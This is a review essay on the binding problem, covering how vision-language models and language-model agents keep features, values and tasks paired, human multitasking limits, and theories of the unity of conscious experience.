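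Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not use the information their probes recover. A vision-language model could receive patches that encode nearly all the feature pairings and still name the wrong colour because it retrieves information from the wrong patch.

### Spatial indexing

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied this lookup in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The model received an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and had to complete the caption. The vector at the caption's last word mainly represented the undescribed object's position in the middle layers, and its colour and shape in later layers.

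To test whether the model used an object's position to find its features, Assouel and colleagues copied the output of attention heads from one image to another. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions only the square. In the second image the objects are swapped, so the unmentioned circle is on the left. Copying the output of certain heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, from the second image to the first pushed the model's answer towards red, the colour on the left of the first image, so these heads carried the circle's position rather than its colour. When the second image had a green triangle in place of the circle, copying the output of heads in layers 21 to 27 pushed the answer towards green, so these heads carried the features themselves.

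The researchers call the position signals position IDs. They work much like a language model's binding IDs, but mark a place in the image instead of an order in the text. Assouel and colleagues estimated the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. In layers 21 to 28, this was 93 to 99% effective at making the model report the other object's colour. The model's method also resembles Schneegans and Bays's spatial model of human memory.

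When objects shared features, the position IDs were weaker and the model made more errors. To test whether the weaker IDs caused the errors, the researchers replaced the vector at the last word in layer 18 with an average from images whose objects had more distinct features. They used only images with the missing object in the same position.

| Grid of objects | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
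|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

A clearer position signal recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that poor position signals caused at least some of the errors. But the replacement vector also gave the model the location of the correct answer, which could have helped even if the original problem was something else, such as matching the caption's words to objects. The position signal also can't explain every error, because the model got 21% of the larger grids wrong even when the features were more distinct. Assouel and colleagues tested only one model and don't know why shared features weaken its position IDs.

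### Pointing at one object at a time

If shared features blur the position signal, making the model write down each position before it describes the object there might help. Some vision-language models already do this. Molmo, an open model, learned to count by writing each object's coordinates and then the total. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Molmo.

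Molmo's training rewarded correct text but did not specify where the model should attend. Its attention still moved from object to object along with the coordinates, and the match was closest in layer 19. When researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, Molmo continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they substituted attention to an earlier object, it did not start again from there. Attention therefore helped determine where the model pointed, but the model also kept some record of its progress.

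Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one to answer immediately and the other to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In the search task, scenes held 50 coloured letters, many sharing the target's colour or shape. Training used 2,000 scenes with at most one target. The tests used new combinations of colour and letter, with 1 to 50 copies of the target.

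Both versions were almost perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the immediate version had probably learned a shortcut that depended on a single target. In the counting task, training scenes contained up to 10 objects and test scenes 11 to 15. The immediate version's accuracy fell to 0% at the higher counts, while the pointing version still did well.

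In the search task, the immediate version also found a single target among 49 distractors, so it could distinguish the target from objects that shared its features, at least under conditions like those in training. Pointing made this ability carry over to different conditions. These results support a narrower claim than Haputhanthri and colleagues' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors.

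In the counting experiments, the version that wrote each object's coordinates before describing it did better than versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates or described the object first, so longer answers alone don't account for the benefit. Writing the position first may help the model attend to the right part of the image before it names the features. It also gives each object its own stretch of text, where a language model can keep its features separate from those of other objects.

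Like human serial attention, the method takes longer when there are more objects. It also needs training examples with coordinates for every object. Haputhanthri and colleagues could generate these examples for their artificial scenes, but they doubt the approach would work for a broad range of tasks and suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative. In photographs, pointing improved generalisation to larger counts, but both versions struggled even with the numbers of objects included in their training.

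## Artificial agents that follow several objects or tasks at once

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a language model that edits files or handles customers' requests. Its actions change which features belong to which objects. If an agent moves a parcel to another shelf, the parcel's old location is no longer correct but usually remains in the text that the model reads.

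An agent also has to keep goals, instructions and permissions with the right task, person or file. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask for a refund, and a manager approves only Alice's. If the agent assigns the approval to Bob and pays him, it has made a binding error. Forgetting the approval would be a memory error, and paying Alice before checking her account number would be a planning error.

### Why tasks that share codes collide

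People can rarely do two demanding tasks at once. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, explain this limit using an experiment Shaffer published in 1975. With a little practice, participants could repeat spoken words aloud while typing written words. Even after long practice, they could hardly ever type the spoken words while reading the written ones aloud. Both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands, so competition for these can't explain the difference.

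The explanation is that people have one internal code for the sounds of words and another for their spelling. Repeating speech needs only the sound code, and copy-typing needs only the spelling code. Dictation turns sounds into spellings and reading aloud turns spellings into sounds, so each needs both codes. Two tasks interfere if they need the same code to represent different words at the same time. If a person hears "cat" and sees "dog", the six possible pairs of tasks give the following results.

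| Tasks | Sound code | Spelling code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat speech and copy-type | cat | dog | Run together |
| Take dictation and read aloud | cat, dog | cat, dog | Collide |
| Repeat speech and read aloud | cat, dog | dog | Collide |
| Take dictation and copy-type | cat | cat, dog | Collide |
| Repeat speech and take dictation | cat | cat | Run together |
| Copy-type and read aloud | dog | dog | Run together |

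When someone takes dictation and reads aloud at the same time, the heard word and the read word are both active in the codes for spelling and sound, and neither code shows which word to type and which to say. This is the binding problem with tasks in place of objects. A separate pair of codes for each task would solve it, but then learning a word's spelling by reading would not help with typing it. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes this as a basic trade-off in neural networks, in which shared codes speed up learning and improve generalisation, while separate codes allow tasks to run in parallel.

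*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) presents a strict version of the rule for collisions. It represents each input and output as a point, and each task as a line from an input to an output. A set of tasks can run together only if no two of them share a point or are connected by another line. If a network has ten inputs, each linked only to its own output, all ten tasks can run at once. If it learns all 100 possible tasks between those inputs and outputs, only one can run at a time, because any two tasks either share a point or are connected by another line that carries an input to the wrong output.

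This rule is too strict for people. Anyone who can take dictation has a connection from hearing to typing, yet Shaffer's participants could repeat speech while copy-typing, so they must have been able to block the connection they weren't using. Musslick and colleagues argue that blocking such connections is the purpose of cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own processing towards a goal. They think control restricts people to one or a few tasks to prevent collisions, not because control itself is in short supply. In *Curse of Compositionality*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen extend this reasoning to how many items people can remember or count at a glance, and attribute both limits to codes that favour generalisation over capacity.

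It is less clear how far the argument applies to language models. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that a model can carry out several distinct tasks, learned from examples in the prompt, in a single inference call. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so "cat" and "dog" don't have to share one, but tasks can still interfere with one another when the model retrieves the word for each task.

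### Changing a pairing

When two boxes swap contents, language models work out the new pairing only when a question requires it, instead of immediately updating their record of every box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* describes how four models from the Gemma and Llama families do this.

In a typical text, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S then change places, and the question is what R contains. Suppose each box starts with the same binding ID as its object, with 0 for R, 1 for S and 2 for T. To answer, the model replaces R's ID of 0 with 1 and retrieves the object whose ID is 1, which is the sock. The sock keeps its original ID.

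The researchers tested this by copying activity from a run on a text with different pairings. When they copied it at the full stop after the exchange, the effect was mostly limited to the box in the question. Copying it at the colon where the answer begins had a stronger effect that was consistent across all three boxes. If the model had rewritten all its records straight after the exchange, copying at the full stop should have worked about as well as copying at the colon. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

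Most of these tests involved a single exchange. Postponing the update saves work if nobody asks about most of the boxes, but after a long series of actions the model may have to follow many changes to answer one question. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* with logs of warehouse and software-release work, each containing 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current contents for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18 of 40, although nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

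Opus also made more mistakes when effects were delayed. It answered 12 of 17 such questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect was recorded where it happened. In one log, a transfer was listed as pending on line 876 and confirmed on line 1007, and Opus then named the wrong parcel for one of the slots involved.

These scores don't measure binding errors alone. A wrong parcel could be one that the slot held earlier or one from another slot, but the error could also come from a mistake in following the chain of moves. Shorter tasks with revised instructions were much easier. In purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints changed along the way, four reasoning models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were invalid, cut short or missing because of technical failures. Guo and colleagues caution that their constructed logs don't show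 how often agents fail in real use.

### Interference from earlier values

An agent can use a value that belongs to the right object but is out of date, such as a customer's old address. Psychologists call the disruption of new memories by older ones proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this interference using 46 categories, such as tools and landforms. Values for the different categories were mixed in one stream, with 3 to 400 values per category, and the model had to give the last value for each category.

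Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the final one. As the number of updates grew, wrong answers came from further back, and eventually models also gave words that had never appeared. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models, but the amount of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

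Length alone doesn't explain the decline. When Wang and Sun kept the stream the same but varied how many categories the model had to report, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to make short lists as long as lists of 20 groups, and the number of groups still largely determined which retrieval mechanisms their models used.

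Guo and colleagues distinguished old-value errors, where a model gives a value that the right variable used to have, from other-variable errors, where it gives a value that belongs to something else, like a swap error in human memory. When they repeatedly changed one variable's value in a text, Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without the changes.

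Other-variable errors were more common when a user changed several preferences in one dialogue, such as meals and music. If the user repeated an old preference near the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 75.5 to 94.5% of the time, even when a different preference had changed more recently. If the user didn't repeat the old preference but changed another one near the question, the model gave an old value 16.0% of the time and a value from another preference 16.5% of the time.

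Guo and colleagues use a simplified transformer to explain why old-value errors build up. The model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value's match score is 2 higher than that of every old value, the model answers correctly 88% of the time with one old value, 51% with seven and 10% with 64. The current value is always the best match, but the old values together take a larger share of the attention as their number grows.

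If this account is right, the current value should still be available when the model gives an old one. Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the current value from the model's activity at the point where it answers. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probes assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Wrong answers despite readable pairings

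Models also make such errors when nothing changes. In the main task of *Legible Failures*, a prompt gave eight entities one obligation each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity's obligation. Among 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers ranged from 2% for Qwen2.5-14B to 89% for Pythia-410M, with a median of about 69%.

Some of these answers may have been obligations that the prompt had not given to anyone. A second version, with six entities, counted only answers that named a listed obligation, so every error was an obligation that belonged to another entity. Eight models made such errors on 11 to 75% of trials. But a model that has forgotten which obligation goes with which entity, and has to choose from the list, will also usually name another entity's obligation, so we can't tell from the answers whether a model made a binding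 error or forgot.

A probe can help to tell them apart. On trials with eight entities that the model got wrong, the probe recovered the right obligation about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. That figure is an average over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, and the highest was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different entity, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so it was detecting the pairing and not just which obligations were present. The right pairing was readable in some of the failures, but not in most.

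The researchers then tried to correct the errors. Whenever the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, they shifted the model's activity from the obligation it was about to name towards the one the probe had read. Accuracy in the six-entity version rose by an average of 17 percentage points. It rose from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B but only from 89.0% to 89.7% in Qwen2.5-14B. The method didn't require knowing the right answer, but the probe's misreadings made between 3 and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

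When Pythia-1.4B made errors, the right pairing was barely readable if a later instruction had replaced it. Guo and colleagues could still read replaced preferences, even in the smaller Pythia-160M, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The two tasks state and change their pairings differently. Neither result shows that the current value can always be recovered.

A model may fail to use a pairing it holds because other remembered items interfere. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) propose that models represent several remembered items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. Another possible explanation is that the model's attention lands on the wrong item. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) compared the two explanations in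 15 models with the N-back task, in which the model reads a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier.

With *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of letters that had appeared one or three places earlier, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. They had registered the letter but assigned it to the wrong place in the series. When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads usually still attended to the right letter, and attended elsewhere on only 7 to 16% of misses.

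Interventions also supported the overlap explanation. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance. Removing half the information about the identity of all the other letters raised it by 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B, this removal increased sensitivity at *N* = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's 2.42 on the easier *N* = 2 task without intervention.

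Gong's result doesn't rule out attention as a cause of other errors. Guo and colleagues found that redirecting attention corrected most of the errors in which several models gave a variable's old value. Several old values of one variable are harder for attention to separate than letters at different places, so models may fail at different stages in the two tasks. Both interventions required the researchers to know which item was correct, which an agent would not know in advance during a task.

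### What the remedies cost

Handling one item at a time reduces interference between items, as pointing does in vision-language models, but it takes longer. In Wang and Sun's task, Llama 4 Maverick would stay close to perfect if asked about two categories at a time, but covering all 46 would take 23 questions. Handling items separately also doesn't stop a model from confusing an item's current value with its earlier ones, since Qwen2.5-7B gave old values even when it had only one variable to report.

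A written record can deal with that history. When Guo and colleagues supplied snapshots, scores of 9 and 18 correct answers out of 40 both rose to 40. But someone or something has to update the record correctly after every action. A program can do this if the actions follow a fixed format. If the model keeps the record itself, an early mistake can carry over into everything that follows.

A correct record also helps less if the old values remain visible. Guo and colleagues added a reminder of the current value just before the question and compared this with directly shifting the model's attention towards that value.

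| Model | Correct without help | With a reminder | With redirected attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 98% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 65% | 89% |

Unlike redirecting attention, adding a reminder doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. For both methods, a program had already worked out the current value from dialogues with a known format. *Legible Failures* tested reminders that came from a probe and could therefore be wrong. These reminders raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across six models, but lowered it from 94% to 89% in the most accurate one. Deliberately wrong reminders lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average.

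A model can also make its own record by reasoning in writing. Wang and Sun found that this helped little in models available by May 2025. In Guo and colleagues' later tests with 256 old values, GPT-4o still gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Reasoning isn't always enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 made errors on the long logs. It also takes extra time and text.

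Giving each task its own context (the text the model reads) removes the competing information. Telling a model to ignore that information works less well. Wang and Sun's instructions to forget earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. A staged exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task worked better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it was after 30 to 45 without it. The old values were still in the text, so a new context that leaves them out should reduce interference further.

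Separate contexts make it harder to use information from one task in another. If Alice's and Bob's requests depend on the same refund policy, each context needs a copy, and a change to the policy has to reach both. Some part of the system must also decide where each new message belongs. If the manager writes only "approved", that part has to work out whose refund the manager means. A mistake would put Alice's approval in Bob's context, where the model would have no record of Alice's request that could reveal the mistake.

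## Feature binding and the unity of conscious experience

A shared location, synchrony, a raised firing rate or an abstract label could each explain how a brain records that a square is red. None of them explains why someone who sees the square while hearing a tune seems to have a single experience of both, because the tune is not a feature that the brain would assign to the square.

Revonsuo (1999) separates the two questions in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*. In stimulus-related binding, neural activity represents the features of an external object as belonging together, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Consciousness-related binding is whatever produces a unified experience. Revonsuo also distinguishes two kinds of unity within experience. Local unity holds among the features of one object, such as the square's colour, shape and place. Global unity holds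 among everything a person experiences at one time, including the square, the tune and the feel of a chair.

Global unity is hard to define exactly. The claim is trivially true if it means only that the experiences belong to the same person, and plainly false if it means that they all concern one object. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers look for a version that is neither trivial nor plainly false, then check whether the usual arguments against unity count against it.

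### Binding without awareness

Revonsuo argues that the two kinds of binding can occur separately. Neurons in anaesthetised animals synchronise when they respond to a single object, although the animals are unconscious. Dreamers see whole objects when nothing is in front of them. But dreams show only that a unified experience doesn't need an external object. It might still need feature binding, because a dreaming brain may group features by the same processes as a waking one. The evidence from anaesthetised animals supports the argument only if synchrony binds features, which is in doubt.

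An experiment with awake participants avoids that assumption. *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding* (2015) reports that participants linked the orientation of a striped patch to its location even when a mask kept them from noticing the patch. This link may take little extra processing, though, because single neurons in V1 already respond to one orientation in one place.

*Dissociation between Awareness and Spatial Coding* (Treccani, Cubelli and colleagues, 2012) reports a different result for colour and position in a patient with neglect, a disorder of attention to one side of space. The patient judged the colour of a central square by pressing a left or right button. A second square, irrelevant to the task, appeared on one side. Healthy people usually respond faster when the second square has the same colour as the central one, and also when it is on the same side as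 the correct button. If they perceive its colour and position as belonging to one object, the size of one effect depends on the other.

Treccani and colleagues studied a patient who was unaware of squares on the left, but whose response times were still affected by the squares' colour and position. The two effects added up, as if the colour and the position had come from different objects. On the right, where the patient was aware of the squares, the effects depended on each other. The researchers concluded that the brain can process single features without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of an object only when the brain binds its features. With only one patient, however, the study could have missed a weak interaction on the left.

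Treccani's later review, *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, limits this conclusion. Patients with neglect, Bálint's syndrome or damage to V1 can join lines and angles into shapes that they are not aware of seeing. The review therefore proposes that awareness depends specifically on binding an object's other features to its location. The masked patches are a problem for this proposal because participants linked orientation to location without awareness. The problem goes away if links that single neurons in V1 provide don't count as this kind of binding.

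The evidence is mixed even for shapes. *Interpreting local visual features as a global shape requires awareness* reached the opposite conclusion from the patient studies. Masks may explain some of the conflict between such results, because they interrupt visual processing as well as hiding the stimulus. If the features of a masked figure are not combined into a shape, the interruption could have caused both that failure and the lack of awareness.

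### Patient D.H.

D.H., who also has neglect, can report the colour, orientation and location of shapes he is unaware of. According to *Preserved recognition of basic visual features despite lack of awareness of shape* (2024), he has trouble recognising objects and faces and reading words, yet he can name the colours inside the outlines of objects he fails to recognise.

In the original feature-integration theory, only bound objects reach consciousness. D.H. is a difficult case for that theory because he is aware of features but not of the object they belong to. However, he can place a colour in a region and give the region's orientation, so his experience seems to contain a partly bound object that lacks a shape.

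This shows little about global unity. An experience can lack a feature without splitting into several experiences, just as people who lose colour vision after brain damage still see shapes and movement together. Binding errors don't split experience either. When R.M. saw a yellow X that wasn't there, he had one experience of a coloured letter, and only the colour was wrong. Revonsuo quotes a patient who could see a person's eyes, nose and mouth clearly, "but they just don't add up". That patient had lost the local unity of a face while apparently still seeing all its parts at once.

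### Seeing colour before motion

Some scientists have questioned global unity, arguing that people become aware of different features at different times. Their evidence is the effect in Arnold's rotating display, where people pair each colour with slightly earlier motion. Moutoussis and Zeki measured this lag in 1997 with a display that alternated between red and green and between upward and downward motion. Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, puts the lag at about 100 ms, Zeki's review *Area V5* at about 80 ms, and other accounts of the work at 70 to 80 ms.

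Suppose colour and direction each change every 250 ms, and the colour changes halfway between two changes of direction. Red then appears with upward motion for 125 ms, followed by downward motion for 125 ms. If people perceive colour 100 ms before motion, they pair the red with motion from 100 ms earlier, so they will see red with upward motion for 225 of the 250 ms, or 90% of the time, instead of half.

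Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that separate systems process colour and motion and finish at different times. The time difference was the same when the colour and motion belonged to different objects, so it doesn't come from the way vision assembles a single object. Zeki went further and proposed that visual consciousness consists of several independent "microconsciousnesses", one for each attribute.

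Both steps can be disputed. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* points out that the response times of visual areas in macaques differ by no more than 20 ms, too little to explain the 63 ms by which colour seems to precede orientation. Several studies also find no lag when people judge whether colour or direction changed first. Nishida and Johnston therefore suggested that the brain marks the times of changes and sometimes matches the wrong marks. Moutoussis replies that people judge order from memory of a brief event, whereas they judge pairing from what they are seeing now.

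An experiment that did not ask people to pair colours with directions supports the lag. After watching red move one way and green the other, people see a stationary red pattern drift opposite to the earlier red motion. Arnold and colleagues found that the strength of this after-effect fitted a delay between colour and motion rather than the pairings on the screen. However, the after-effect could reflect processing that happens before awareness.

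Even if colour reaches awareness before motion, it doesn't follow that each has its own microconsciousness. People in these experiments report seeing red together with upward motion. The delay changes which colour they experience with which motion, but it doesn't show that they experience colour and motion separately.

### Synchrony, feedback and multiple drafts

If experience is unified, some process in the brain presumably makes it so. Engel, Singer and colleagues proposed that neural activity contributes to awareness only if it is synchronous. Revonsuo and colleagues tested this in 1997 with a picture of random dots in which viewers see a three-dimensional shape once their eyes fuse the picture correctly. The dots stay the same, so any change in brain activity should come from the change in what the viewer sees.

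EEG recordings of eight participants showed no difference in activity around 40 Hz between looking steadily at the dots and looking steadily at the shape. This activity did increase as the shape was emerging, between 500 and 300 ms before participants pressed a button to report it. Pressing a button takes a few hundred milliseconds, so the increase probably ended at about the moment they first saw the shape. Revonsuo concludes that synchrony may help to construct a unified percept but isn't what the percept consists of, because the percept outlasts the synchrony. However, like other scalp recordings, these could have missed synchrony in small groups of neurons, and the experiment concerned only the local unity of one shape.

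Other theories give this role to the feedback that follows the first forward pass of visual signals. In *The function of conscious vision*, Victor Lamme links conscious vision to the point when the visual system has combined all the elements of an image and resolved its ambiguities. If a mask or a magnetic pulse to the brain cuts this process short, the person seems to have no conscious sensation, although the brain has still detected many features and can act on them. In *A new low*, Kozuch describes a strong version called local recurrency theory, which holds that feedback loops within the visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness, given certain background conditions.

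Local recurrency theory has lost support to two rivals. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, and higher-order theories hold that this happens when the brain represents its own perceptual state. Kozuch notes that both rivals now face contrary evidence too. Global workspace theory has an advantage in explaining global unity, because a workspace can hold a seen square and a heard tune together, while loops in the visual cortex involve only the square.

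Neuroscientists disagree about whether to look for the unity of conscious experience in single neurons, groups of neurons or the whole brain. Revonsuo compares this to an old disagreement about respiration, which biologists located first in the lungs, then in the blood and finally in the cell.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that consciousness is a single unified stream. In his multiple drafts model, the brain produces many partial interpretations in different places, and they never come together at one place or moment to be experienced. Dennett and Kinsbourne also distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening, just as a newspaper can report that two events were simultaneous even if news of them arrived hours apart. On this view, the question of exactly when colour became conscious may have no answer. Moutoussis finds the distinction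 awkward because it is unclear how the brain could know the true timing of outside events. Dennett's critics add that the square and the tune still seem to occur together, and that a theory of unity has to explain why they seem to.

### Can information flow explain unity?

*The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks* (Percy and Agarwal, 2026) applies the question of unity to neural networks. An earlier paper with Percy as first author, *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, classes the binding of features, places and senses as functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does with information, whereas phenomenal binding concerns experience. The paper relates phenomenal binding to a problem for panpsychism, the view that even the basic parts of matter have some form of experience. Panpsychists have to explain how many small subjects could make up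 one larger one, and according to the paper, other theories of consciousness face the same difficulty.

The combination problem is the difficulty of explaining how separate experiences could combine into one. It goes back to William James, who in 1890 imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word. If each man whispers all the words he has to the next, the last man will know the sentence, but only because he now has all of it himself, not because the twelve minds have combined. Sending every signal in the brain to one neuron wouldn't give that neuron the whole experience in this way, since its firing rate is a single number and can't convey both a square and a tune in any detail.

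James's example suggests an argument about any network:

1. A network consists of separate units, and each unit responds only to the signals that reach it.
2. A complete account of these signals states which units influence which others, and therefore what the network can do.
3. The account would be the same whether one subject experienced everything together, many subjects each experienced a part, or nobody experienced anything.
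4. The account therefore doesn't explain why there is a single subject.

The argument applies to brains as much as to computers, because neurons are separate units that exchange signals. Someone who accepts it and also believes that human experience is unified has to explain that unity by something other than the signals. One proposal is the brain's electromagnetic field, which is continuous. But one could also ask why the field should belong to one subject, and where that subject ends.

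Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what a system does, reject the third step. They think that once a theory explains how a person can compare the square with the tune, remember both and report that they occurred together, there is no further fact to explain. But they still need to explain why there seems to be one. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) offers an answer that relies on binding. A system that can bind "red" to "car" can also bind "sensory experience of" to "the red car", and thereby represent the car as something it is experiencing. This is only another inference, but the system doesn't recognise it as one, so experience seems to it as real as the car and beyond the reach of any functional theory.

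The same idea could extend to unity if a system labeled both the square and the tune as part of one present experience. The main dispute is over whether that would be enough. A functionalist would say that a system has a unified experience if it represents its experience as unified in all the right ways. Someone persuaded by James would say that the label is one more piece of information, and that the third step applies to it as well.

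### Claims about artificial systems

Language models use binding IDs to match people with countries, and slot attention can keep a square's colour with its shape. Revonsuo wrote in 1999 that binding in a simulated network gives no reason to believe that consciousness is involved, and evidence that people can bind features without awareness supports that caution.

The theories also disagree about what else a system would need to be conscious. A transformer passes signals only forward through its layers as it computes each token, so it lacks the loops that local recurrency theory requires, unless feeding each new token back in as input counts as a loop. Salehi and colleagues' small vision network does have such loops, so a supporter of the theory must either accept that this network might be conscious or specify which background conditions it fails to meet. Workspace theories require information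 to be available throughout the system, and higher-order theories require the system to represent its own states. If unity depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, a computer could reproduce every signal in a brain and still lack unity.

Binding errors don't rule out consciousness either. A vision-language model that reports a yellow X after being shown a red X and a yellow O has made the same mistake as R.M., who was conscious when he made it.
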